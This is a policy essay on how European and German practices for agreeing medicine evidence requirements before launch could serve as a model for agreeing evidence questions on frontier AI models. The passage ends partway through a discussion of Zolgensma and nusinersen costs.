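# Agreeing Evidence Questions Before Launch: Health Technology Assessment Advice as a Model for Frontier AI

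## What early scientific advice is and why it might matter for frontier AI

Early scientific advice, also called early dialogue, is a consultation in which the developer of a medicine asks the bodies that will later judge the medicine what evidence they will need. It usually happens before the main trial, while the company can still change the design. Some of these bodies are regulators, which decide whether a medicine may go on sale. Others are public organisations that carry out health technology assessment (HTA), the systematic evaluation of what a medicine, device or procedure adds compared with existing care. Governments and insurers rely on HTA when they decide what to fund. *A systematic review of the early dialogue frameworks* (Ibargoyen-Roteta, Galnares-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) reports that some European HTA bodies began to offer advice in 2009.

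Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, has no established counterpart to early scientific advice. Developers test their models and publish some of the results, and everyone who has to act on those results is limited to what the developer chose to measure. A consultation before release could in principle settle which questions the evidence gathered after release must answer. No government or company appears to run such a scheme, so any account of how one might work has to draw on practice in both health care and AI governance.

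### Two judgments on one medicine

In most public health systems, a new medicine has to satisfy a regulator and then a payer. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* (Ofori-Asenso, Hallgreen and De Bruin, 2020) explains that the regulator asks whether the benefits for patients outweigh the risks, while the health technology assessment (HTA) body, working for the payer, asks whether the product offers useful and affordable benefits compared with what doctors most commonly use. A company's evidence can therefore satisfy the regulator without answering the HTA body's question.

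Suppose a company tests a new tablet for type 2 diabetes by giving it to 400 patients and a placebo to another 400 for 26 weeks. Blood sugar falls clearly in the group on the tablet, the side effects are mild, and the regulator approves it. The payer's assessors then review the same evidence and find that doctors already prescribe an older, cheaper tablet for these patients, which nobody in the trial took. Blood sugar is also a surrogate outcome, a laboratory measure that stands in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks and kidney failure, and 26 weeks is too short to observe many of those. Although the trial was sound, the assessors cannot learn from it whether the new tablet is better than the old one. Including a third group on the older tablet would have added some cost at the start, but the company would now need to run another trial to make that comparison.

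The gap is common enough to matter. NICE, the HTA body for England, recommended only 56% of the medicines that the European regulator approved between 2000 and 2018, though cheaper or better alternatives may partly explain why it did not recommend the rest.

Assessors usually state their question in four parts, abbreviated as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For the diabetes tablet, the population might be adults whose blood sugar stays high on their first treatment. The intervention is the new tablet, the comparator is the older one, and the outcome is heart attacks over five years. The comparator is the existing treatment, system or practice against which assessors judge the new one. It is the main source of difficulty in the example, and it is often a problem in practice too. Ibargoyen-Roteta and colleagues cite an analysis of NICE's advice on medicines from 2009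 to 2015, in which the most common issues included the choice of comparator and how far trial results would apply to ordinary practice in the National Health Service.

Trials before launch cannot settle everything, so data on heart attacks over five years may have to come from post-launch evidence, which doctors, hospitals or the developer collect once a product is in ordinary use. Such data are of little help if nobody decided beforehand what would count as an answer. An evidence objective is a question fixed in advance, together with the outcome, comparison and threshold that will be used to answer it and the date by which the answer is due. For the tablet, the question could be whether, within three years of launch, patients who take it have at least 10% fewer hospital admissions for heart failure than similar patients on the older tablet. The threshold and date are additions to PICO,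 and they make it possible to judge that the product has failed.

### From briefing document to written answer

Regulators have had longer than HTA bodies to work out how to give advice, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, publishes its procedure step by step. EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* shows that the company does most of the early work. It registers and uploads a briefing document on EMA's mandatory template. The document introduces the medicine and lists specific questions, each with the company's proposed answer. The maker of the diabetes tablet would therefore write that it plans to compare the tablet with a placebo for 26 weeks, give its reasons, and ask whether EMA agrees, rather than ask EMA what trial to run. EMA reminds companies in its guidance that they remain responsible for developing the product.

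EMA first checks that the questions are suitable for advice. Two members of its Scientific Advice Working Party then act as coordinators, and each forms a team of assessors from national agencies. Each team writes its own report and drafts a list of issues, which the whole working party discusses. The working party can ask for more documents. It can also call the company to a meeting, particularly when it disagrees with the plan and wants to propose an alternative. It consults other EMA committees, sometimes outside experts, and often patients. It then merges all this into a single response, which EMA's committee for human medicines adopts and sends to the company.

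HTA bodies follow much the same process, but focus more on comparators and costs. Ibargoyen-Roteta and colleagues found in 2022 that NICE's standard service held a three-hour meeting in week 10, delivered its report in week 18, and charged between £38,024 and £91,051. The French body, HAS, charged nothing.

### Why companies follow advice that does not bind them

EMA's advice binds neither EMA nor the company. HTA bodies of the EU member states now offer joint consultations, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) states that the resulting document has no legal effects on anyone either. A company is free to ignore the advice. It can also follow every recommendation and still fail, because the trial may show that the medicine does not work.

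Companies nevertheless have good reason to follow the advice, since the bodies that give it will also judge the product. They also face some softer pressure, because EMA's assessment reports on newly authorised medicines have since 2019 summarised the advice and noted whether the developer complied. On the HTA side, EUnetHTA 21's *Public Consultation Comments and Responses* (2023), from a consortium of European HTA bodies, called the recommendations non-binding but added that developers would have to explain deviations in the dossier they later submit. Facey, Henshall and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Evidence Production for Health Technology Assessment*, wanted assessors to keep their requirements unless they had good reason to change them, and companies to deliver what they agreed or justify the change.

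The advice is also normally confidential. EMA keeps the details private while a medicine is in development, arguing that disclosure could discourage research. The public sees only anonymised and aggregated summaries of the joint consultations, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3169* (2024) requires outside experts to sign a confidentiality agreement before taking part. HAS also bars staff and experts who take part in a dialogue from later assessing the same product.

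Because the advice is secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether it does any good. Facey and colleagues could offer little more than the account of one participant at a closed meeting, who reported that advice on five products had changed the design of late-stage trials and helped to settle on an acceptable comparator. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Secrecy would be harder to defend for AI, because the public is one of the parties that need the evidence.

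### Evidence about frontier AI today

Most evidence about a frontier model comes from its developer, whose staff run evaluations ("evals") before release. These are sets of tasks that show, for instance, whether a model can write working attack code. *AI Model Registries* (2024) reports that developers already do such testing, but describes the science behind it as nascent and evals as unable to guarantee safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still finds no stable scientific consensus and attributes this to the pace of technical change. Developers often report their results in a system card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and limits. The same paper calls the adoption of such documents uneven and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system.

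Government institutes in Britain and the United States and some private evaluators also test certain models before release, generally with access that the developer grants. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if a model shows them. After release, companies watch for misuse and collect incident reports. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act now makes some of this work a legal duty by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate those risks.

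The people who use this evidence need it for different purposes. A security agency wants to know whether the model gives attackers something that existing tools do not. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must decide whether a provider has met its obligations. A hospital or bank that deploys the model needs to know whether it does a particular job better than the current staff and software. Members of the public, most of whom did not choose the system, have an interest in what harm it does and to whom.

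The problem in the diabetes example also arises here. Suppose a developer shows that its new model refuses nearly every request for help with malware. The security agency now has part of the evidence it needs, but the bank still doesn't know whether its clerks will make fewer mistakes, and more malware testing won't help it find out. One set of evidence might have served both if someone had asked them beforehand what they needed. That assumption needs checking, because even in medicine, where two bodies assess one product for one disease, their requirements overlap only in part.

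PICO can be applied to AI, though imperfectly. The population becomes a group of users or a class of tasks, and the comparator may be an older model, a search engine or a human worker. The intervention is harder to define because, unlike a tablet, whose chemistry stays the same, an AI system can change at any time. A developer can alter the model, its instructions or its safeguards, sometimes without announcing a new version. An evidence objective for AI would have to specify the exact system it covers and what happens when that system changes.

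In medicine, as in AI, much of the evidence about a product comes from its developer. Manufacturers usually sponsor their own trials, and *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes developers and their contractors producing the data. The main difference is that an AI developer faces fewer outside checks, such as ethics review and inspection, and also controls who may examine the model and the records of its use.

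### Evidence, questions and permission

Debates about AI oversight often run together three things that a consultation of this kind has to keep apart.

Some evidence may be required before release. A government might require a developer to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and hand over the results before launch. The parties can also agree on a question before release and answer it afterwards, such as whether a bank's clerks make fewer mistakes after a year with the model. Permission is separate from both, and is an authority's decision that the developer may release the model at all.

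Advice, permission and a duty to report results can each exist without the others. A developer can owe test results to an authority that has no power to stop the launch, and an authority can grant permission without asking for anything further. EMA sharply separates advice from permission by limiting the questions it accepts. A company may ask whether its planned control group is appropriate, but not whether the results of its late-stage trial are good enough for authorisation, because that question belongs to the application.

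The Ada Lovelace Institute offers a usable test for which questions can wait until after release. In its discussion of approval gates, the points at which a developer needs a regulator's consent to continue, it says a gate works best once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. Some risks, such as unequal effects on different groups, may become identifiable only when the intended use is clear, so questions about them can reasonably wait for post-launch evidence. The question of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to be answered before release, because the first clear evidence afterward might be an attack. An agreement on later questions is therefore no substitute for testing before release, and a developer that offered it as one would deserve suspicion.

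### The nearest existing proposals

Several authors have proposed parts of this arrangement, and the Ada Lovelace Institute came closest. Drawing on interviews with 20 experts, it looked at how FDA oversight could apply to foundation models, its term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Two of the practices it examined closely resemble early scientific advice. In a pre-submission, a developer gets feedback from the FDA, for example on the protocol of a planned study. The FDA and the developer also agree on endpoints, the outcomes that a trial will measure, before the trial begins. The institute suggested that AI companies give regulators similar information before large training runs, and that regulators set standard endpoints and thresholds once they have agreed on benchmarks. However, the proposal is based on a regulator that decides whether to approve a product, and it includes little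 about what a payer would assess, which is how much the product adds to existing practice.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a related idea. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. They might later have to submit a risk assessment, including their plans for evaluations and testing, and independent assessors could comment on it. This would in effect be advice on a test plan, though it concerns evidence from before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a system of permission, in which a developer would have to show before deployment that its model and the safeguards around it meet a list of requirements, most of which exist before the project starts.

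In *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) examine for NICE how its assessment methods may need to change when the product is a frontier AI system for use in health care. Borrowing the advice procedure for general-purpose models is a larger step, because it would cover models whatever their use, not only those assessed as health technologies.

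The payer's influence is probably the hardest part of this model to reproduce for frontier AI. A drug company takes non-binding advice seriously because an HTA body will later help decide whether anyone pays for the medicine. Among the users of AI evidence, the EU AI Office has legal powers over a developer, and a large customer can switch to a competitor. But a security agency may have only its access to the model, which the developer can withdraw, and the public has even less leverage.

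## European advice from regulators and HTA bodies

A company that consults a regulator and an HTA body separately can receive two sets of advice that no single trial could follow. In July 2010, EMA and several national HTA bodies began piloting parallel advice to prevent this. In parallel advice, a regulator and one or more HTA bodies examine the same development plan in one procedure. Researchers have since counted how often the two sides agree and how often companies follow the advice. These counts are some of the few quantitative data on whether one body of evidence can serve several decision-makers.

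### The pilot, 2010 to 2015

The company sent a single briefing document to EMA and to the HTA bodies it wanted advice from. Ofori-Asenso and colleagues report that the company could usually invite up to five HTA bodies, any of which could decline. The regulators and participating HTA bodies then met the company at EMA. EMA gave one answer for the EU's regulators, while each HTA body spoke only for itself. In the early years, HTA bodies generally gave their views only at the meeting, so the main record was the minutes, which the company wrote.

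According to the European Medicines Agency's *Report of the pilot on parallel regulatory-health technology assessment scientific advice* (2016), companies had completed 63 procedures by the end of 2015, 29 of them that year. Typically, three HTA bodies took part. In the 59 procedures for which EMA breaks down attendance, NICE joined 51 and the G-BA, Germany's Federal Joint Committee, joined 39. Patient representatives attended 2 of 11 procedures in 2014 and 17 of 29 in 2015, after EMA began routinely inviting them. Small and medium-sized companies made 11% of the requests, compared with 27% of requests for EMA's ordinary advice.

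The results therefore come mostly from larger companies and rely heavily on two HTA bodies. The companies also picked their own advisers, but they had little to gain by leaving out a strict HTA body, because it would judge the medicine later anyway. An AI developer with the same freedom could invite only the friendliest evaluators, because the others would not judge its model later.

### How often the answers agreed

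Tafuri, Pagnini and colleagues (2016), in *How aligned are the perspectives of EU regulators and HTA bodies?*, reviewed the minutes of these meetings. They excluded 12 of the 43 procedures, mostly because the minutes were too general or no HTA body had taken part. In the other 31, they found 375 questions on which they could compare an HTA body's answer with EMA's. Two appraisers independently rated every answer. They recorded full agreement when the HTA body clearly shared EMA's view, partial agreement when it added only minor concerns or requirements, and disagreement when it objected outright or added a major requirement that EMA had not mentioned.

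The HTA bodies gave 588 answers, of which 70 were too unclear to rate. Of the remaining 518, 317 (61%) agreed fully with EMA, 118 (23%) agreed partly and 83 (16%) disagreed. Agreement varied widely by the subject of the question. In the table below, partial agreement makes up the rest of each row.

| Subject of the question | Full agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patient population | 77% | 9% |
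| Endpoints | 60% | 12% |
| Other design features, such as length, dosing and statistics | 60% | 21% |
| Overall evidence on efficacy and safety | 59% | 23% |
| Comparator | 44% | 30% |

The comparator comes last, as the diabetes example suggested it would.

Tafuri and colleagues also compared the HTA bodies with one another and found agreement in 87% of 650 pairs of answers. They used a looser scale for this comparison, counting minor differences as agreement. On that scale, with full and partial agreement added together, agreement between the HTA bodies and EMA was 84%. The HTA bodies therefore disagreed with each other almost as often as with the regulator, and more often on length, dosing and statistics (29% against 21%). Anyone planning evidence for both regulators and payers should expect different payers to want different evidence, and the same surely goes for banks or hospitals that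 buy an AI system.

The 61% figure reflects the positions the parties held by the end of the meeting, after the company had explained itself and everyone had looked for a way forward. Nobody measured agreement at the start, so the study doesn't show how much of it the procedure created. The minutes came from the companies, which may have remembered the discussion as smoother than it was. Most of the researchers worked for EMA or for the HTA bodies whose agreement they were measuring. The ranking of subjects seems more reliable than the percentages, because it stayed the same whether the researchers counted unclear answers as agreement or as disagreement.

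A high average can also be misleading, because some questions matter more than others. A trial can meet an HTA body's requirements on population, dosing, length and endpoint and still be almost useless to it if the comparator is wrong.

### One trial for two judges

Ofori-Asenso and colleagues describe a case in which EMA and an HTA representative disagreed about the comparator. A company had a new medicine for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease that makes breathing difficult. It planned to compare the medicine with a licensed one in its pivotal trial, the main study behind an application for approval. EMA accepted the plan, but the HTA representative asked for a comparator that doctors routinely prescribed even though it was not licensed for that use.

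Both positions make sense. A regulator has already weighed the benefits and risks of a licensed comparator, so it knows how to interpret a good result against one. But the payer's patients were taking the other treatment. The HTA body would have had to guess how the new medicine compared with ordinary care if the company had kept its plan, and EMA would have lost a comparator it knew well if the company had simply switched.

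The company added a third arm (group of patients) to the trial. One group would take the new medicine, another the licensed comparator and the third the unlicensed one. EMA could compare the first group with the second, and the HTA body could compare the first with the third, so the patients on the new medicine would count in both comparisons. If each arm needs 300 patients, a two-arm trial satisfying only one body would need 600, the three-arm trial 900 and two separate trials 1,200. We cannot tell from the agreement on design whether the extra arm later helped the medicine to win funding.

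Some disputes were easier to resolve. In one of the procedures that Tafuri and colleagues studied, EMA accepted a placebo comparator but the HTA bodies wanted an active treatment. The parties agreed to add the experimental medicine to standard care. In another, some HTA representatives doubted that a surrogate endpoint would reflect what patients experience, so the company offered a further endpoint that included quality of life. Sometimes the company followed one side's preference. Ofori-Asenso and colleagues mention a company with a medicine for a rare cancer that adopted the comparator the HTA bodies wanted, although EMA had accepted another.

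Tafuri and colleagues examined seven procedures in which at least one HTA body still disagreed with EMA about the comparator after the meeting. A three-arm trial was the obvious solution in two, and one needed a redesigned trial. In the other four, the parties discussed an indirect comparison, which estimates how two treatments compare by using separate trials that share a reference, such as a placebo.

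An indirect comparison saves the cost of another trial arm but gives a less certain result. Suppose the new diabetes tablet lowers a measure of blood sugar by 0.9 points more than a placebo in one trial, and the older tablet lowers it by 0.7 points more than a placebo in another, each with a standard error of 0.1. The new tablet then seems better by 0.2 points, but the standard error of that difference combines the errors of both trials and is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the assessors cannot rule out that the new tablet is no better. They must also assume that the two trials enrolled similar patients.

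An extra comparator may cost much less for AI than it did in the lung trial, at least when it is another piece of software. A tester can run the same thousand tasks on last year's model for little more than the price of computing. But if a bank wants to know how its clerks perform with the new model, with the current software and with neither, somebody has to recruit and observe three groups of clerks.

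### What companies did with the advice

Agreement at a meeting does little good if the company then runs the trial it had already planned. *The impact of parallel regulatory–health technology assessment scientific advice on clinical development* (Tafuri, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) used three databases to trace the studies for which companies had sought parallel advice between 2010 and 2015. In 12 of 21 studies, the company used comparators that met the needs of the regulator and at least one HTA body. The primary endpoint (the main outcome on which a trial succeeds or fails) met the needs of both in every study.

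"At least one HTA body" is a generous standard when three usually took part. Ofori-Asenso and colleagues report that only 8 of the 21 studies satisfied both the regulator and more than half of the HTA bodies on the comparator. In seven, the company followed the regulator alone, and in two it followed neither side. No company changed its comparator solely on the advice of HTA bodies. This is to be expected, since a company needs approval before it can sell a medicine to payers. When the two sides want different things and the company can afford only one of them, it tends to follow the side that can stop the launch.

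That finding points to a problem for frontier AI. A consultation might bring together a security agency, the EU AI Office, a hospital and a consumer group, but the developer will probably design its tests for whichever of them can do the developer the most harm. Inviting the weaker parties lets them state their views but gives them little influence.

In a second study, *Building HTA insights into the drug development plan*, Wang, McAuslane and colleagues (2022) collected information from nine large companies on 153 products. They recorded 68 advice meetings with HTA bodies about 46 of the products. Parallel meetings with a regulator and HTA bodies changed the development plan in 58% of cases and confirmed it in the rest. Meetings with a single HTA body changed the plan in 46% of cases.

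Those figures seem to favour parallel advice, but the 58% is only 7 of 12 meetings. If two of the seven had merely confirmed the plan, parallel advice would have ranked below meetings with one HTA body. The companies also judged for themselves whether advice had influenced them, and a changed plan may be worse, or more expensive without being better.

Wang and colleagues found that advice led to changes in 56% of cases when the meeting came before the pivotal trial began and in 39% when it came afterwards. Companies that did not follow advice mostly said that it was unfeasible or had come too late. Companies that asked for advice before the trial typically did so about ten months ahead. Few AI developers could wait that long between settling a test plan and starting the tests, and even the 18 weeks that NICE's standard service took would be a large part of the interval between two models.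 A consultation on AI would have to be faster or cover questions that stay the same from one model to the next.

### Whether the advice improves results

Ofori-Asenso and colleagues cite an analysis by Hofer and colleagues of applications to EMA from 2008 to 2012. Of the applications whose developers had received and followed EMA's advice, 85% won marketing authorisation, compared with 41% of those whose developers had not followed it. These figures concern regulatory advice alone, not advice from HTA bodies.

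The two groups of companies probably differed in other ways that affect approval, a problem statisticians call confounding, so we can't conclude that following advice doubles a medicine's chances. A company with a promising medicine, plenty of money and experienced staff can run the trial that EMA recommends. One with a doubtful medicine or little cash may run a less rigorous trial, and its application may fail for reasons that better advice could not have fixed.

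A made-up example shows that differences in the quality of medicines could alone produce almost the gap that Hofer and colleagues found. Suppose that strong medicines win approval 90% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time, and that advice makes no difference. If nine in ten of the companies that follow advice have strong medicines, their approval rate will be 84%. If only two in ten of the others do, theirs will be 42%. A difference in quality this large is perhaps unlikely, and it would be surprising if designing a trial to the regulator's wishes had no effect. But approval rates alone cannot separate the effect of the advice from the quality of the medicine.

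A further difficulty is that EMA both recommends a study design and later assesses whether the evidence is good enough. Approval therefore partly reflects whether the company did what EMA asked, which is useful for the company to know but doesn't show that patients got a better medicine. A study in which one body advises and another judges would tell us more. Wang and colleagues mention one in which NICE found that a higher proportion of medicines that had received its advice earned a rating of added clinical value from HAS, the French body. Confounding remains a problem, because companies may seek NICE's advice mainly for the products they are most confident in.

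Choosing at random which companies receive the advice they ask for would be a much better test, because those that received it and those that did not would otherwise be alike on average.

Confidentiality makes even modest research difficult. To find out whether a company followed its advice, a researcher has to know what the advice was. Tafuri worked at EMA, and Wang and colleagues relied on companies' answers, which they could publish only in aggregate. EMA's published summaries of advice are of limited help because they don't cover medicines that developers abandon before applying. Tafuri and colleagues suggest that advice can give a company a clear signal not to proceed with part of its plan. If so, some of the most valuable advice may have stopped bad trials, which outsiders cannot count.

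*Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* (Gravanis, Berntgen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reform of EU medicines law proposed in 2023 includes publishing high-level information about advice when a medicine is authorised. That would help, but it would again leave out medicines that are never authorised. EMA's case for secrecy is strongest while rivals could still profit from knowing a company's plans. For an AI model, that case weakens at release, so an agreement on evidence could require the developer to publish the questions then, before anyone knows the answers.

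### Joint scientific consultations

The pilot became a regular service, and the HTA network EUnetHTA joined it in 2017. Since 12 January 2025, Regulation 2021/2282 has given the HTA side a permanent legal basis. Its Coordination Group, whose members represent the EU countries and come mainly from HTA bodies, advises a developer on planned studies through a joint scientific consultation. It later carries out a joint clinical assessment on behalf of all member states, comparing the finished product's clinical effects and safety with those of existing treatments.

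Joint clinical assessment began with new cancer medicines and with advanced therapies, which use genes, cells or tissues. It will extend to medicines for rare diseases in January 2028 and, in 2030, to the other new medicines that go through EMA's central procedure. The Commission also selects certain high-risk medical devices and diagnostic tests for assessment.

In Article 16, the European Parliament and Council limit consultations to products that are likely to undergo a joint clinical assessment and whose clinical studies are still being planned. The planning requirement should prevent much of the late advice that companies complained about to Wang and colleagues. Developers apply during fixed periods. If there are too many eligible requests, the Coordination Group chooses among them by criteria such as unmet medical need and likely effect on patients, and it must explain any refusal.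 The service is free, according to a European Commission slide presentation.

A developer can ask EMA for advice in parallel with advice from the HTA bodies. The European Commission's procedural rules then require the developer to send the same briefing package to both sides at the same time. EMA and the HTA subgroup exchange their lists of issues, and a representative from each co-chairs a single online meeting. The developer then receives an advice letter from EMA and an outcome document from the Coordination Group. The rules coordinate the timing of the two but do not require them to agree.

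Developers can no longer choose their HTA advisers, as they could in the pilot. A subgroup of the Coordination Group appoints an assessor and a co-assessor from different countries, and other members can comment or add recommendations that apply only to their own country. The law also requires the assessors to recommend randomised trials with direct comparisons whenever appropriate, which should make indirect comparisons a fallback.

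The outcome document is not binding and is closer to an informed forecast of what member states will need, so following it carries a risk. When the medicine comes up for assessment, the Coordination Group draws up the PICO again according to what member states need at that point, and standard care may have changed since the advice was given. A developer could run exactly the trial that the advisers recommended and find that several countries now want a comparison with a newer treatment. Comparators become outdated much faster in AI, so evidence about AI would need some rule for this situation.

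European advice may sometimes replace national advice rather than add to it. In *From Joint Clinical Assessment to National Decisions*, D'Oca, Adriano and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff of their own employer, the drug company MSD, about 25 European countries. In five of these, companies could already consult the national HTA body on the design of late-stage trials. In some countries, including France, a joint consultation may prevent a company from consulting the national body. The developer would then get the common view but lose the chance to ask about one country's particular needs.

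So far, the numbers are small. Barbuto (2026), in *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, gave the position on 29 June 2026:

| Procedure | Begun since January 2025 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Joint scientific consultations | 14 | All 7 from 2025 completed; 7 started in 2026 |
| Joint clinical assessments | 18 | 1 completed, 3 discontinued, 14 ongoing |

The Coordination Group planned up to ten consultations for 2025, according to *European Commission Opens First Request Period for Joint Scientific Consultations*, a notice from NCPE, Ireland's HTA body for medicines. Few of the consultations involve the regulator. In *Regulatory/ HTA interface under the HTAR*, Berntgen (2026) counted three parallel consultations completed from the 2025 intake by the end of March, and Barbuto lists two among those that started in 2026. The voluntary pilot completed 29 parallel procedures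 in 2015 alone. Joint advice is evidently slow to scale, although the comparison is a little unfair because each HTA body in the pilot spoke only for itself, while the Coordination Group has to produce one document for the whole EU.

The gap between the number of consultations and the number of assessments will probably widen. Remap Consulting reports that the Coordination Group expected about 50 joint clinical assessments of medicines in 2026, but only 8 to 12 consultations. If that ratio lasted, no more than about a quarter of assessed medicines would have had joint advice.

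It's also too early to know whether the consultations work, because the medicines now under assessment almost certainly began their main trials before the first consultation. The people involved still treat the question as open. ISPOR's *Parallel Joint Scientific Consultations under the EU HTA Regulation*, the outline of a conference panel from a professional society for health economics, asks how useful the first parallel consultations were and how far they influenced development plans. Evidence of better funding decisions will take years longer, because the trials have to finish first.

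### Advisers who later judge

When EMA consulted the public on the parallel advice pilot in 2014, four advocacy groups, including Health Action International Europe, objected to the practice in principle. They called it regulatory capture, meaning that an authority comes to serve the industry it oversees. They considered the process opaque and believed that people who take part in decisions should not also give advice.

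The European Medicines Agency replied that advice has to come from the people who will judge the results. Otherwise a company may run a trial that the regulator later finds inconclusive, after patients have accepted risks by taking part. Written guidelines, which the critics thought sufficient, go out of date and do not cover the most innovative research.

Each side has a point. A company has less reason to follow advice from someone who doesn't speak for the body that will make the decision. But a person who recommended a design may find it hard to criticise that design three years later, even without any improper influence. EMA pointed to a study by Tafuri and colleagues, which examined a random 15% of the cases where regulators and HTA bodies had agreed on a comparator and found that EMA's reasons were ordinary regulatory ones. This eases the worry that the regulator might start to think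 like a payer, but it hardly addresses the critics' main complaint that both regulators and HTA bodies might become too close to the company.

EU law now partly separates the two roles. Under Article 8 of the Regulation, the assessor and co-assessor who prepare a joint clinical assessment must be different from those who prepared the consultation on the same product. The same people may be appointed only in exceptional circumstances, when the necessary expertise is not otherwise available. The Coordination Group must then approve the appointment, and the assessors must record the justification in the assessment report. The rule covers only these two leading roles, and the same Coordination Group approves the advice and later endorses the assessment.

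This seems a sensible compromise, although it uses up scarce experts. Gravanis and colleagues discuss the same principle at EMA and observe that knowledge of a product gained at the advice stage would be valuable at the assessment. They write that keeping the leading roles separate is feasible but takes careful management and enough staff. This separation would be harder in an AI scheme. Perhaps a few dozen people in a given country can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and many of them may already have worked with the developer. The exception could easily become the norm, and the duty to justify and publish each use of it would then be more useful than the rule.

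### Tovorafenib and the decisions that stay national

On 9 June 2026 the Commission published the first completed joint clinical assessment. It concerns tovorafenib (Ojemda), a medicine for children with low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments* (2026) reports that all member states endorsed the assessment. On 20 April the Commission had given the medicine a one-year conditional authorisation, which lets the company sell it while gathering further data.

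The assessors worked from a dossier that the developer supplied, but the law limits the developer's control over the result. The dossier must include all available studies that could inform the assessment, with enough documentation for the assessors to check its accuracy. The assessors can also consult patient registries and other databases. The developer may point out factual errors in the draft and mark information as confidential, but it may not comment on the results. The Commission published the tovorafenib assessment together with the dossier and the comments it had received, so outsiders can see far more of the assessment than of any advice that comes before one.

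A developer that fails to deliver a complete dossier, even after a second request, loses the joint assessment. It also loses its protection against duplicate requests. Member states may not ask again for evidence already submitted at EU level, but this rule lapses if the Coordination Group stops the assessment for lack of a proper dossier. The company may then face separate demands from every country. This suggests a source of leverage that doesn't depend on a payer, because a frontier AI developer might accept one demanding set of questions to avoid a dozen overlapping ones.

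Article 9 limits the report of a joint clinical assessment to a medicine's relative effects and the certainty of the evidence. The assessors may not rank outcomes by importance, say which patients should receive the medicine or draw a conclusion about its overall added value. Member states make those judgements, and they also decide on price and funding.

Suppose an assessment finds that a new cancer medicine delays tumour growth by three months compared with existing treatment A, and by two weeks compared with existing treatment B. A country whose hospitals use A may decide to pay for the medicine, while a neighbouring country where doctors prefer B may refuse. Neither has made a mistake, even though both relied on the same report. A third country that uses neither treatment can ask the developer for more data and do its own analysis.

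Member states must give the report "due consideration" and attach it to their own assessment, but they can reach their own conclusions. D'Oca and colleagues expect practice to range from only attaching the report to using it as the entire clinical part of a national assessment. In their survey, respondents for 10 of the 25 countries feared that the new step could delay funding decisions, while those for 11 expected no net effect. The respondents all worked for one company and answered before any medicine had gone from joint assessment to national decision, but their answers do show how much is unsettled. So far, the law has member states share only the description of the evidence. A similar arrangement for AI could let a security agency and a hospital rely on the same test results while drawing different conclusions about the system.

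The conditional authorisation of tovorafenib also raises the question of what happens when new data arrive. Under Article 14, the Coordination Group must update an assessment if its first report specified that further evidence would require this, and it may do so at a member's request. Most of D'Oca and colleagues' respondents thought a joint reassessment unlikely and expected national bodies to take account of new data themselves. National bodies also differ in their powers to obtain such data. The G-BA, for instance, can order a company to collect them after launch.

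## German orders for data collection after launch

The advice that European bodies give to companies is not binding. German law goes further for some medicines that reach the market with little evidence, and lets the G-BA order the manufacturer to answer a set question with data from ordinary care. This is called *anwendungsbegleitende Datenerhebung*, or routine practice data collection. Such an order is close to a compulsory evidence objective, because the G-BA sets and publishes the population, comparator, outcomes and deadline. Yet more than six years after the G-BA opened its first procedure, no medicine has been reassessed using the data.

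### From the order to the new assessment

The G-BA can use this power only for medicines against rare diseases and for those with a conditional or exceptional authorisation, which regulators grant before the usual evidence is complete. It first checks whether there is a gap in the evidence and whether collecting data could realistically fill it (Berenstein, 2025, *Erfahrungen mit der anwendungsbegleitenden Datenerhebung (AbD) und Nutzung von Registerdaten*). It looks at the authorisation file, the number of patients and the available registries, which are databases that record how people with a given disease fare under treatment.

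If the prospects look good, the G-BA commissions a concept from IQWiG, its scientific advisory institute. The concept covers the question in PICO form, the data source, the length of observation and a rough number of patients. IQWiG's methods report *Scientific elaboration of selected aspects of the generation and analysis of routine* (2025) notes that the institute usually writes the concept before the medicine is authorised, when little is known about the size of its effect. The G-BA then hears experts and issues the order, which takes effect when the medicine goes on sale.

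The company then writes a study protocol, which sets out whom the study will include and what doctors will record, and a statistical analysis plan, which specifies the calculations. The G-BA and IQWiG review both and can demand changes. During collection, the company has to report its progress and interim results, and the G-BA reviews the collection at least every 18 months. At the end, the company submits a dossier and the G-BA reassesses the medicine's added benefit. The new rating influences the price insurers pay.

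Some of the planning can happen before launch, but the study runs while the product is on sale. Berenstein considers the late start one of the procedure's main weaknesses and proposes letting the G-BA issue orders before launch. In the meantime, the G-BA can limit prescribing to clinics and doctors who take part in the data collection.

The G-BA cannot demand a randomised trial, because lawmakers wanted doctors to remain free to choose the treatment. Many of the later difficulties come from that restriction.

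### Zolgensma and nusinersen

The first order concerned Zolgensma (onasemnogene abeparvovec), Novartis's gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Infants with the severe form, type 1, may never sit up and can lose the ability to breathe unaided. Doctors give Zolgensma once, as an infusion. Since 2017 they have also been able to use nusinersen (Spinraza), which they inject into the spinal canal every four months.

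*Die Anwendungsbegleitende Datenerhebung* (Dörnbrack, 2025) puts the price of the gene therapy Zolgensma at €2 million, and that of nusinersen at €600,000 for the first year and €320,000 for each later year. Nusinersen therefore costs €1.88 million over five years and €2.2 million over six. Zolgensma would save money from the sixth year onward if its effect lasts and the child needs no other treatment.

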